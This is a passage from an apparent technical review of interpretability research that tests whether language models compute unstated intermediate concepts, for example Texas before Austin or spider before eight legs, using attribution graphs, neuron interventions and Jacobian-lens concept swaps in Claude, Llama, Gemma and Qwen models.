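Here k is the number of hops, p the number of bits used to store each number, d the length of the residual stream and H the number of attention heads per layer. The relations come before the name, so the model can't compute any bridge entity at their positions. Those positions can only pass on a description of the whole chain of relations, and each attention head carries a limited number of bits. A longer chain can require a longer description and therefore more layers.

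The proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the starting person, and it applies to the worst-case set of relations. Its bound is also very weak for networks of ordinary size. GPT-2's smallest version has d = 768 and H = 12, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million, and the formula would allow a single layer to handle more than a million hops. The evidence that these models reason step by step comes from the experiments that replaced activations, not from the proof. Csordás and colleagues saw no sign that large pre-trained models use deeper layers for longer chains, so those models may have learnt a different method.

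Yao and colleagues cut the number of four-hop training questions a model needed from 2 million to 100,000 by training it in stages. They began with two-hop questions, added three-hop questions in the next stage and four-hop questions in the last. Layers that find the first bridge entity developed in the early stages, and later stages built on them. When they trained the same architecture for the same number of steps with all three kinds of question mixed together from the start, it still needed 2 million four-hop questions, so the reduction came from the order of the questions.

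## The capital of the state containing Dallas: an attribution graph

Researchers who train a model on invented facts know in advance which intermediate variables to look for. This is harder to know with a commercial language model, which has learnt from an enormous amount of text and may use steps that nobody would think to test for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied one such model, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced an output back to the features that contributed to it, without first deciding what the steps should be.

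Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether Haiku first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised a similar sentence.

### Building the graph

The method, which comes from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The researchers use features instead of individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

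1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x_k is the residual stream at layer k, the features there have activations a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k), and the imitated output at layer n is the sum of D[k, n] a_k over all layers k up to n. E and D are learnt matrices, and JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero. Training also penalises activity, so only around a hundred features are active at each token. The version for Haiku has 30 million features in total.

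2. They substitute these features for the MLPs. The resulting replacement model is an imperfect copy. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. Nothing in the graph leads into an error node, so the graph can't explain what the node contains.

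3. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt and hold them fixed, along with some rescaling factors. The graph can then show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads moved it.

4. They calculate the connections. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a weight, and these effects add up. For example, if a "Texas" feature had an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 towards a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2 to that feature's input.

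5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that contribute most to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

6. They read samples of text that activate each remaining feature, give the feature a label, and group features with related meanings and similar roles by hand. The simplified diagrams in the paper show these groups.

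With the error nodes in place, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku, and the researchers have to test it by changing activations in Haiku itself.

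### Two routes that meet at Austin

In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because its features make the model more likely to output the name of a capital city. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise the probability of "Austin", directly through connections to the output and indirectly by activating "say Austin" features.

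In the graph, the two routes act jointly, like the two beliefs in Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's example. Neither is enough by itself to single out Austin, because Texas has many cities and "say a capital" would fit Sacramento equally well.

The graph also contains a shortcut in which "Dallas" features connect directly and positively to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs two-step reasoning alongside shortcut reasoning.

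Grouping the features hides differences between them. One of the "Texas" features is active on text about Texas law and government, which has little to do with the question. Another feature, late in the network, is active just before the model would output "Austin" and makes that output less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

### Inhibiting Dallas and inserting California

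To test the graph, the researchers inhibited each group of features in the original model by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual activation. This disturbs the model more than setting the features to zero would, and it never happens in normal use because JumpReLU can't output a negative number.

Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activation of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. If the edits had merely damaged the network, both routes should have been affected each time. The pattern suggests that Haiku represents the state and the kind of answer needed as separate parts that can vary independently, as Chalmers's definition requires.

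With "Dallas" inhibited, Haiku still named state capitals, but of other states. With "say a capital" inhibited, it still responded to the part of the question about the state containing Dallas, but its completions weren't capitals.

For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues first built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same layout, with "California" and "say Sacramento" where the first graph had "Texas" and "say Austin". They then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

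A stored link between the question and its answer can't explain this result, because the prompt still says "Dallas" and no ordinary text would give Sacramento as the capital of Dallas's state. The edit also left out the "say Sacramento" features, which reduces the risk that it copied in the answer. Some "California" features might still promote "Sacramento" directly, as "Texas" features do for "Austin". But inhibiting the "say a capital" features stopped Haiku from naming a capital without any edit to the "Texas" features, so the state alone doesn't seem to determine the answer.

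The swap shows that the route through the state can control the answer, but not that the shortcut is unimportant. The edit was strong enough to outweigh whatever "Dallas" contributed directly to "Austin", and it may have been stronger than the normal signal from "Texas".

Similar swaps worked with other places, but places that weren't US states needed larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places "fit" less naturally into the mechanisms active on the original prompt. Perhaps the later features respond specifically to US states, and a country activates them only because its representation is partly similar to a state's. If so, Haiku's mechanism is less general than a single rule for finding the capital of any territory.

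These swaps all ask for a capital, so they don't test whether Haiku uses the same "Texas" features for other questions about the state.

### A diagnosis missing from the prompt

"Texas" follows from "Dallas" by a single familiar fact, but Lindsey and colleagues also studied a medical case in which the intermediate variable depends on several pieces of information. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly elevated liver enzymes. The model must then name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

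Haiku's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both indicators of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, and Haiku hadn't written it before choosing its answer. Yet features that are most active on that word, or in discussions of the condition, were active.

In the graph, the details of the case together activate the preeclampsia features. Pregnancy has the strongest effect, followed by blood pressure and then the remaining symptoms. The preeclampsia features then activate features for further symptoms of the condition, including the two in Haiku's most likely answers. Weaker evidence in the prompt also activates features for an alternative diagnosis, a biliary disorder such as an inflamed gallbladder.

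When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off. Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disorders. This is more informative than if Haiku had only lost its original answer, because the new answer fits the other diagnosis it had represented. It is not quite a full swap, because the researchers removed one diagnosis without inserting another of their choice.

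The case bears on two parts of the interaction criterion, since several internal states combine to produce the diagnosis, and the diagnosis then affects several further states. The link from preeclampsia to visual disturbances could be a stored association, like the link from Texas to Austin. But representing the diagnosis, like representing Texas, lets many prompts share the same few associations.

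Lindsey and colleagues are careful to call this a textbook case, and they give graphs for three more. In one, the patient has a sudden severe headache, and Haiku produces a question about neck stiffness, with features for bleeding around the brain as an intermediate step. In another, a student has fever, confusion and a stiff neck, and Haiku produces a question about a rash, with meningitis as the intermediate step.

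The last case is less clear. A man has fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku asks about chest pain. Features for heart failure receive input from the swollen ankles and shortness of breath, as they should. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also promote the answer, but they receive only weak input from any listed symptom. The researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku was comparing the two conditions. They think the model uses many heuristics in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

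### Why changes in the output count most

The procedure guarantees some of the agreement between a graph and the experiments that test it. A transcoder feature writes to many layers, so the researchers have to choose an intervention layer, up to which they apply the change. Before that layer, they hold the activations at altered values and block any knock-on effects, so a feature there must change by exactly the amount the graph predicts for a direct effect. If inhibiting "Dallas" weakens a "Texas" feature in one of these earlier layers, the result is not evidence about how Haiku normally works.

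The layers after the intervention are computed without constraint, so the graph's predictions about them can fail. A direct effect may be real but too weak to matter compared with mechanisms missing from the graph. An indirect effect, such as one from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", may exist only in the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that experiments generally agreed with their graphs in broad outline, with some deviations.

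Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on Haiku's output. It comes from the original model after its own later layers have run, and readers can see that "Austin" has become "Sacramento" without trusting the label on any feature. By this standard, the California swap and the change of diagnosis are the strongest results, and the figures for how much one group of features lowered another's activity are weaker support.

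Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their published examples are a biased sample. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes, which they describe as existence proofs. Even in these cases, they think they have captured only a small fraction of what the model does.

To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, and they tried to run the confirming experiments only after picking a case. So the selection probably favoured prompts with an interpretable graph more than prompts where the interventions happened to work. Haiku may still use intermediate steps on the other three quarters of the prompts, because a transcoder can miss the relevant features.

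Holding attention fixed also hides some mechanisms completely. For example, when Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, the features for "opposite" seem to act largely by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph can't show. Similarly, the Dallas graph can't show why any attention head attends to "Dallas".

A graph can also divide up a computation differently from earlier accounts of the same behaviour. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. In Goodfire's graph for one later year, the most influential feature promoted large numbers with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could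 favour "62" for a war that began in '90. Training the transcoder, building the graph and calculating what each feature promotes don't involve changing the model's activations, so these steps can't show which description is closer to what GPT-2 does.

### The same circuit in Llama's neurons

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku's internals, but several have repeated the Dallas experiment on models with public weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the answer through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of using a transcoder. This leaves no reconstruction error, so error nodes aren't needed. They used a simplified version of the model to calculate each neuron's influence, but ran their tests on the original.

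Their method picked out 257 influential neurons on the Dallas question. They chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories in Haiku, although the model (Llama) and the units (neurons) are different.

Some of the match comes from how Arora and colleagues selected the neurons. They looked for meaningful ones using automatically generated descriptions, and they already knew the categories from Haiku. The descriptions are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'".

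The interventions are more convincing. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas" made Llama name the capitals of other states, much as Haiku did when "Dallas" was inhibited. Because they chose the multiplier separately for each group, the results show how a group can affect the answer but don't measure how much it normally contributes.

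They then tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of the same kind. They could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them by changing only that neuron's activation, to between zero and twice its normal value. The model would then answer "Texas" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

This result is useful because the model outputs the intermediate answer when the second step fails. Yu and colleagues saw something similar when LLaMA 2 answered with Mozart's mother instead of her husband. If a model went straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", there would be no obvious reason for it to output "Texas" instead, although the word "state" in the question might lead it to name a state.

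### Grouping without human judgement

Researchers who group neurons by hand can easily see the groups they hope to find, so two further studies automated the grouping. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues describe each neuron by how much each input word contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. A clustering algorithm then groups neurons with similar descriptions, and language models write a label for each group. On the groups that people had already made for the Dallas question, the automatic labels predicted the neurons' inputs about as well as an expert's labels did, and predicted their effects on the output better.

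They ran the pipeline on the same 50 questions in the same Llama model, with 64 groups, and then set each group's activations to zero. Before any change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question.

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
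| "Not southern capitals", an inhibitory group | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

With the first group removed, the model again gives the state as an answer. "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", in which case the model still names a capital, but that of a state neighbouring Texas.

In the second row, "Austin" is still the most likely answer with the "Dallas Texas" group at zero. Other neurons may carry the same information about the state, or the shortcut from Dallas may account for the remaining support for "Austin", and zeroing a group can't distinguish between these explanations. Most of the other groups had little effect when Arora and colleagues removed them one at a time, which also suggests a good deal of redundancy.

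In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) returned to transcoder features in a smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, using a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features. They label a feature by checking where it is active on a few extra prompts and applying fixed rules. For example, one feature is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and could be a detector for that word. On the extra prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital".

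This procedure sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin". A published graph of the same prompt, labelled by people, has 21 features in five groups.

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by swapping features. In one test, they tried to make Gemma answer "Austin" on the prompts for the other 49 states. Swaps using the Dallas features chosen by automatic labels worked on 40 prompts, and those using human labels worked on 38. Features chosen only for their large influence in the graph worked on six, and random features from the same layers never worked.

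They then tried every pair of states and added three other kinds of two-hop question. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer.

| Question | Swaps tried | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
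| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The graph holds attention patterns fixed, but these swaps let attention respond to the change, so the result doesn't depend on fixing them. The controls also rule out the possibility that any sufficiently large disturbance would produce the same result.

The headline figures overstate the evidence for an intermediate step. Birardi and Paulo could replace the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of them, and they counted a swap as a success if any of the seven options worked. They also searched for a better swap strength when the first attempt failed. Inserting features for "Sacramento" may make the model answer "Sacramento" without using California, so the 72.8% doesn't measure how often the state controls the answer. It shows that the labels pick out features with the expected effects, and some of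 those features represent the state, which the prompt doesn't name.

Nevada, Maine and Vermont were among the states that hardly ever worked as targets. Even without an intervention, Gemma gives the capitals of these states a low probability and often doesn't rank them first. A small model may represent Vermont correctly but still not reliably get from Vermont to Montpelier.

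## Swapping unspoken intermediate concepts in Claude models

The swaps on the Dallas prompt all concerned capitals. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied one swap to several different questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They used newer Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and a method that doesn't require a dictionary of labelled features.

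### One direction for each word

The researchers use the Jacobian lens, which assigns each token in the model's vocabulary, such as "spider" or "ant", its own direction in the residual stream at each layer. Roughly, a small push along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to output "spider", immediately or later in the text.

1. They run the model on ordinary text. Call the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t h(ℓ, t), and call its value after the last layer, at the same or a later position t′, h(final, t′).

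2. They calculate the Jacobian, ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t). This matrix gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of the earlier activation on each number of the final one.

3. They average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each: J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

4. They multiply by the model's output matrix W, which turns a final activation into a score for each token. Each row of W J(ℓ) is the direction for one token.

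*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes each of these vectors as the direction in which a small change raises the word's score fastest, on average across contexts.

The averaging matters because an activation can have effects specific to one prompt. If the question is how many legs a spider has, pushing the activation towards "spider" makes the model more likely to say "8". Across a thousand unrelated passages, effects like this should mostly cancel, leaving the direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

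The researchers read an activation h by ranking all the words according to softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h)), where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves h unchanged. The two methods agree closely in the last layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results at earlier layers where the logit lens mostly gives noise.

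Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from its middle layers. It tended to skip the intermediate concept. On a question where that concept was Mars and the answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" first.

The researchers don't train the Jacobian lens on labelled concepts, so it can't make the inference in place of the model, as a probe might. But finding a concept with the lens doesn't show that the model uses it, which is also true of the logit lens.

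### Eight legs become six

One of the prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it does appear in the lens output for Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

For a swap, they put the two word directions side by side in a matrix V = [v_spider, v_ant]. They then calculate how much of each direction the activation h contains, c = V⁺h, exchange the two amounts, and write the result back:

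h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ swaps the two numbers in c. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of "spider", adds 4 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The calculation needs V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, because the directions for different words can overlap, as *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) points out. The researchers make this change at every token position, across a range of layers.

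The procedure uses no information about legs. The "ant" direction comes from ordinary text, and the later layers have to compute "6" from it.

Similar swaps worked on tasks that relied less on factual recall. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". In another test, swapping a rhyme that the model had apparently planned changed the words leading up to it. The lens also showed the partial results of a sum in the order the calculation requires.

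In another example, the prompt lists past choices between A and B, ending in A, and says that the latest outcome made the model either happy or sad. The model must consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. Although the prompt mentions both options, the lens mainly shows words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for the "repeat" words with those for the "switch" words reversed the model's choice in both versions.

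Gurnee and colleagues tested such swaps on 50 two-hop questions. For each, they replaced the bridge entity with a random one of the same kind and counted a success only if the model's top prediction became the right answer for the new entity. This happened on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps that used directions from the logit lens or the tuned lens worked substantially less often in all three models.

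This is a stricter test than Birardi and Paulo's on Gemma, because the researchers replaced only the bridge entity.

### Could the swap have copied in the answer?

The "ant" direction might overlap with the direction for "6". Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also insert a little "6" in place of "8", and the model would not need to work out the answer from the animal.

To test whether bridge swaps worked only because they contained the answer, the researchers compared them with direct swaps of one answer for another, at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If so, both kinds should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials, the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median, so the model seems to use the bridge entity before it has computed the answer. This is better evidence of order than the layer at which each concept first becomes readable, because it depends on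 when changing the concept affects the output.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered a subtler alternative. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic commissioned. His example is the question of which city is the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might derive a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and, in parallel, determine that the answer should be a capital city. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly "Frenchness" plus "capital city", adding the two gives the answer without a second lookup.

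On this account, the model has still inferred something that the prompt doesn't mention, and two internal states together determine the output. But the model never identifies France and then uses France to find Paris. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for the Claude results. If it were right, "France" and "Paris" would both contain Frenchness, so swapping either should work about equally well, but in the middle layers swapping the bridge entity worked much better. The explanation also seems less natural for the spider, because there is no obvious reason why the direction for "8" should be the sum of a spider-like quality and a request for a number of legs.

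### Inside and outside the lens directions

A concept's word direction might be only a small part of how the model represents it. To find out how much that part matters, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the bridge entities without using the lens. For example, they represented China by averaging the residual stream over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracting the average for all the bridge entities.

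They split each of these representations into a lens component and a remainder. The lens component is the best approximation they could make by summing 25 word directions with nonnegative weights. It accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the representation. They then ran swaps on 90 two-hop questions, using each component separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
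|---|---|
| The directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens component held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows whether the remainder works by itself. After the remainder is swapped, later layers might detect the new country and write it into the lens directions, which would then affect the answer. The researchers blocked this by holding the bridge entity's amounts in those directions at their normal values throughout the forward pass. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect depends on the lens directions.

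A small part of the representation (10–15%) has most of the effect on the answer, although a probe might identify China very accurately from the rest.

It is unclear what the 25 directions represent. Some might represent words closely associated with China, including possible answers, and holding those fixed could suppress the answer itself. Averaging over different questions should reduce this problem, since no single answer fits them all, but may not remove it.

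### One swap for several questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap could change the answers to several questions. They used prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of", and exchanged "France" for "China" in exactly the same way each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four kinds of question, which gave 12 possible swaps for each question and 192 in total. The new item's answer ranked first in 76 swaps, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

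Success rates varied widely by type of concept. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps between number words never succeeded. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded, and swaps between animals rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the new item's answer often appeared further down the list of candidate answers. Failures were most common when the original item was only weakly present in the lens directions before the swap.

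The researchers give two possible reasons for the result on number words. The model may process small numbers without using these directions, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for the words.

Because these prompts name the country, the experiment doesn't involve an inferred variable. It shows that different operations use the same representation of France, but not that they would do so if the model had to infer the country. Another experiment addresses that case with a different variable, the language of a passage.

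### Spanish answers and Spanish prose

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was evident but never stated, then asked it to do one of several tasks. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
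| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish prose | Spanish prose |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

The last task used a Spanish passage with a French sentence inserted. A model that relied on the swapped representation might have missed the change in language, since it would have treated the surrounding text as French too.

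The first four rows are some of the clearest evidence so far that different operations can share an inferred variable. The model must infer the language from the passage, and a single edit changes its answers to four different questions to match the new language. The model must combine the language with the question each time, because "French" alone doesn't determine whether to answer "Bonjour" or "Franc". Across eight passages, answers to such questions followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected.

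The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, including those where changing it had no effect. The model presumably relies on other information about the passage's words and grammar to continue in Spanish. The swap applied only to the question's tokens, so later positions could also still use the passage's activations.

A second contrast involved the number of characters in a line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65".

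They then asked for the first letter of the count. The model normally answered "F", as in "forty-six", but answered "S" after the swap. The count is an intermediate variable that the model infers and uses without writing it down. The results were similar across 11 passages.

These contrasts limit how far the successful swaps generalise. A model may use a shared form of a variable for one task and a separate, specialised form for another.

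### Removing the active concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what Sonnet 4.5 could do with the most active lens directions removed. At each token, over a range of layers, they found the ten strongest directions and removed the activation's component along each. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those might simply have stopped it from saying the answer. They made the intervention stronger by applying it to a wider range of layers.

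The heavy version of the deletion reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions from almost perfect to near zero. It disturbed most next-word predictions on ordinary documents much less, so the drop didn't come from destroying the model's ability to handle text.

The researchers then compared the effect on 14 tasks. Even the heavy version had almost no effect on classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, choosing the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, or answering a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. But Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than usual at completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. On these tasks and the two-hop questions, it performed well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

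Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. Alternatively, it may partly reflect the form of the answer. The model mostly had to pick from a few options or copy something from the text in the tasks where performance held up, whereas it had to produce the answer itself in the tasks where performance fell. Performance dropped sharply on trivia questions, though many need only one fact, and was unaffected on multiple-choice exams, some of which require reasoning.

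The results on school mathematics problems support the researchers' interpretation more directly. The deletion harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered the same problems immediately. The model has to produce an answer in both cases, but writing out the steps reduces how much it has to represent internally. The two-hop result is also hard to explain as a general failure to produce answers, since the swaps show that the model uses some of these directions to reach its answers.

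### Failed swaps and longer names

The Jacobian lens has a direction for each token, so it has none for a concept whose name takes several tokens. For "photosynthesis", it can show at best the fragment "phot". The researchers built a "template lens" to handle such concepts. They had Claude write passages that led up to a given word without using it, averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, and compared the result with the averages for other words. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

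On 112 swaps between entities with names of different lengths, the original lens did much worse on longer names, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths. But templates can pick up the answer too early, much as the tuned lens does, so a successful swap with the template lens is weaker evidence of an intermediate step.

In the larger models, 30% of the original two-hop swaps failed. Long names can't explain these failures, because all 50 bridge entities were single tokens. The model's representation of an entity may differ from the direction for its name, or the model may have had another route to the answer, such as a shortcut like the one from "Dallas" to "Austin". A failed swap doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

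The lens also lists words without the relations between them. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" together, but not whether the model represents the legs as belonging to the spider. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and most lists from the first third of the network are noise. They don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them.

### A replication on an open model

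Outsiders can't repeat these experiments exactly because the weights of Anthropic's models are not public. Anthropic released its code and prompts, and Nanda had an advance draft. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They calculated their lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000, which probably made little difference, since Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were almost enough.

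Nanda says that they replicated the paper's core claims, but the results varied considerably between tests.

| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Naming an item the model has chosen | Weak positive effect of swaps |
| Holding a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because the data allowed only one right answer |
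| Two-hop questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge entity |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

In the two-hop experiment, the most important one here, swapping the bridge entity seemed at first to have a weak effect, but comparing this with answer swaps removed the main reason to think Qwen used the bridge entity first. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If so, the "Frenchness" explanation that he rejects for Claude may be right for Qwen on these questions. He thinks the rhyme and arithmetic failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

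Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models store some intermediate variables in a form that many later operations can use, and he calls the paper's evidence for this overwhelming. He had already suspected it, and he gives particular weight to the choice between A and B and to the arithmetic results, though his group didn't reproduce the arithmetic results. His replication supports the lens as a way to find concepts that affect a model's output, but it doesn't independently confirm that a model uses an unspoken bridge entity to reach its answer. The evidence for that currently comes from Anthropic's experiments with Claude and from other methods, such as the swaps in Gemma and Llama.

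Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda's group also found that the lens often showed these tokens after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse, a pattern the original paper had not looked for. Pushing the activations away from these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda presents the finding as preliminary because the group chose prompts in which the phrases were prominent, and because deleting the phrases had little effect.

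A later post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that a test of the Jacobian lens failed on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The test concerned the claim that the lens corrects for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer, and so can read layers that the logit lens can't. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large production models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have the same organisation. The failure is therefore evidence against assuming that the lens works on every transformer, but only weak evidence about whether the swaps in Claude worked for the reasons Gurnee and colleagues give.

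## A rhyme word chosen before the line is written

Most of the swaps in Claude models changed an answer that the model was about to give. A rhyming couplet takes longer to finish, and the rhyming word comes last. As Anthropic explains in an account for general readers, the second line has to rhyme with the first and also make sense.

A model writing a rhyming line could choose sensible words one at a time and consider the rhyme only at the last word, but then there might be no rhyming word that fits. Or it could represent a suitable rhyme word before starting the line and choose the earlier words to lead up to it. The rhyme word would then be an intermediate variable, because it would affect the rest of the line before it appeared in the text.

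### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, the token before "His". Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which were active at the line break. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the meaning coming together at the last word.

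The researchers tested the graph by changing those features in Haiku. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", by injecting a feature for "green" found in a different poem. To find out where the edit mattered, they steered at one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and promoting "green". The probability of the final word changed only when they steered at the line break.

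The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" replaced this phrasing with wording that suited "habit".

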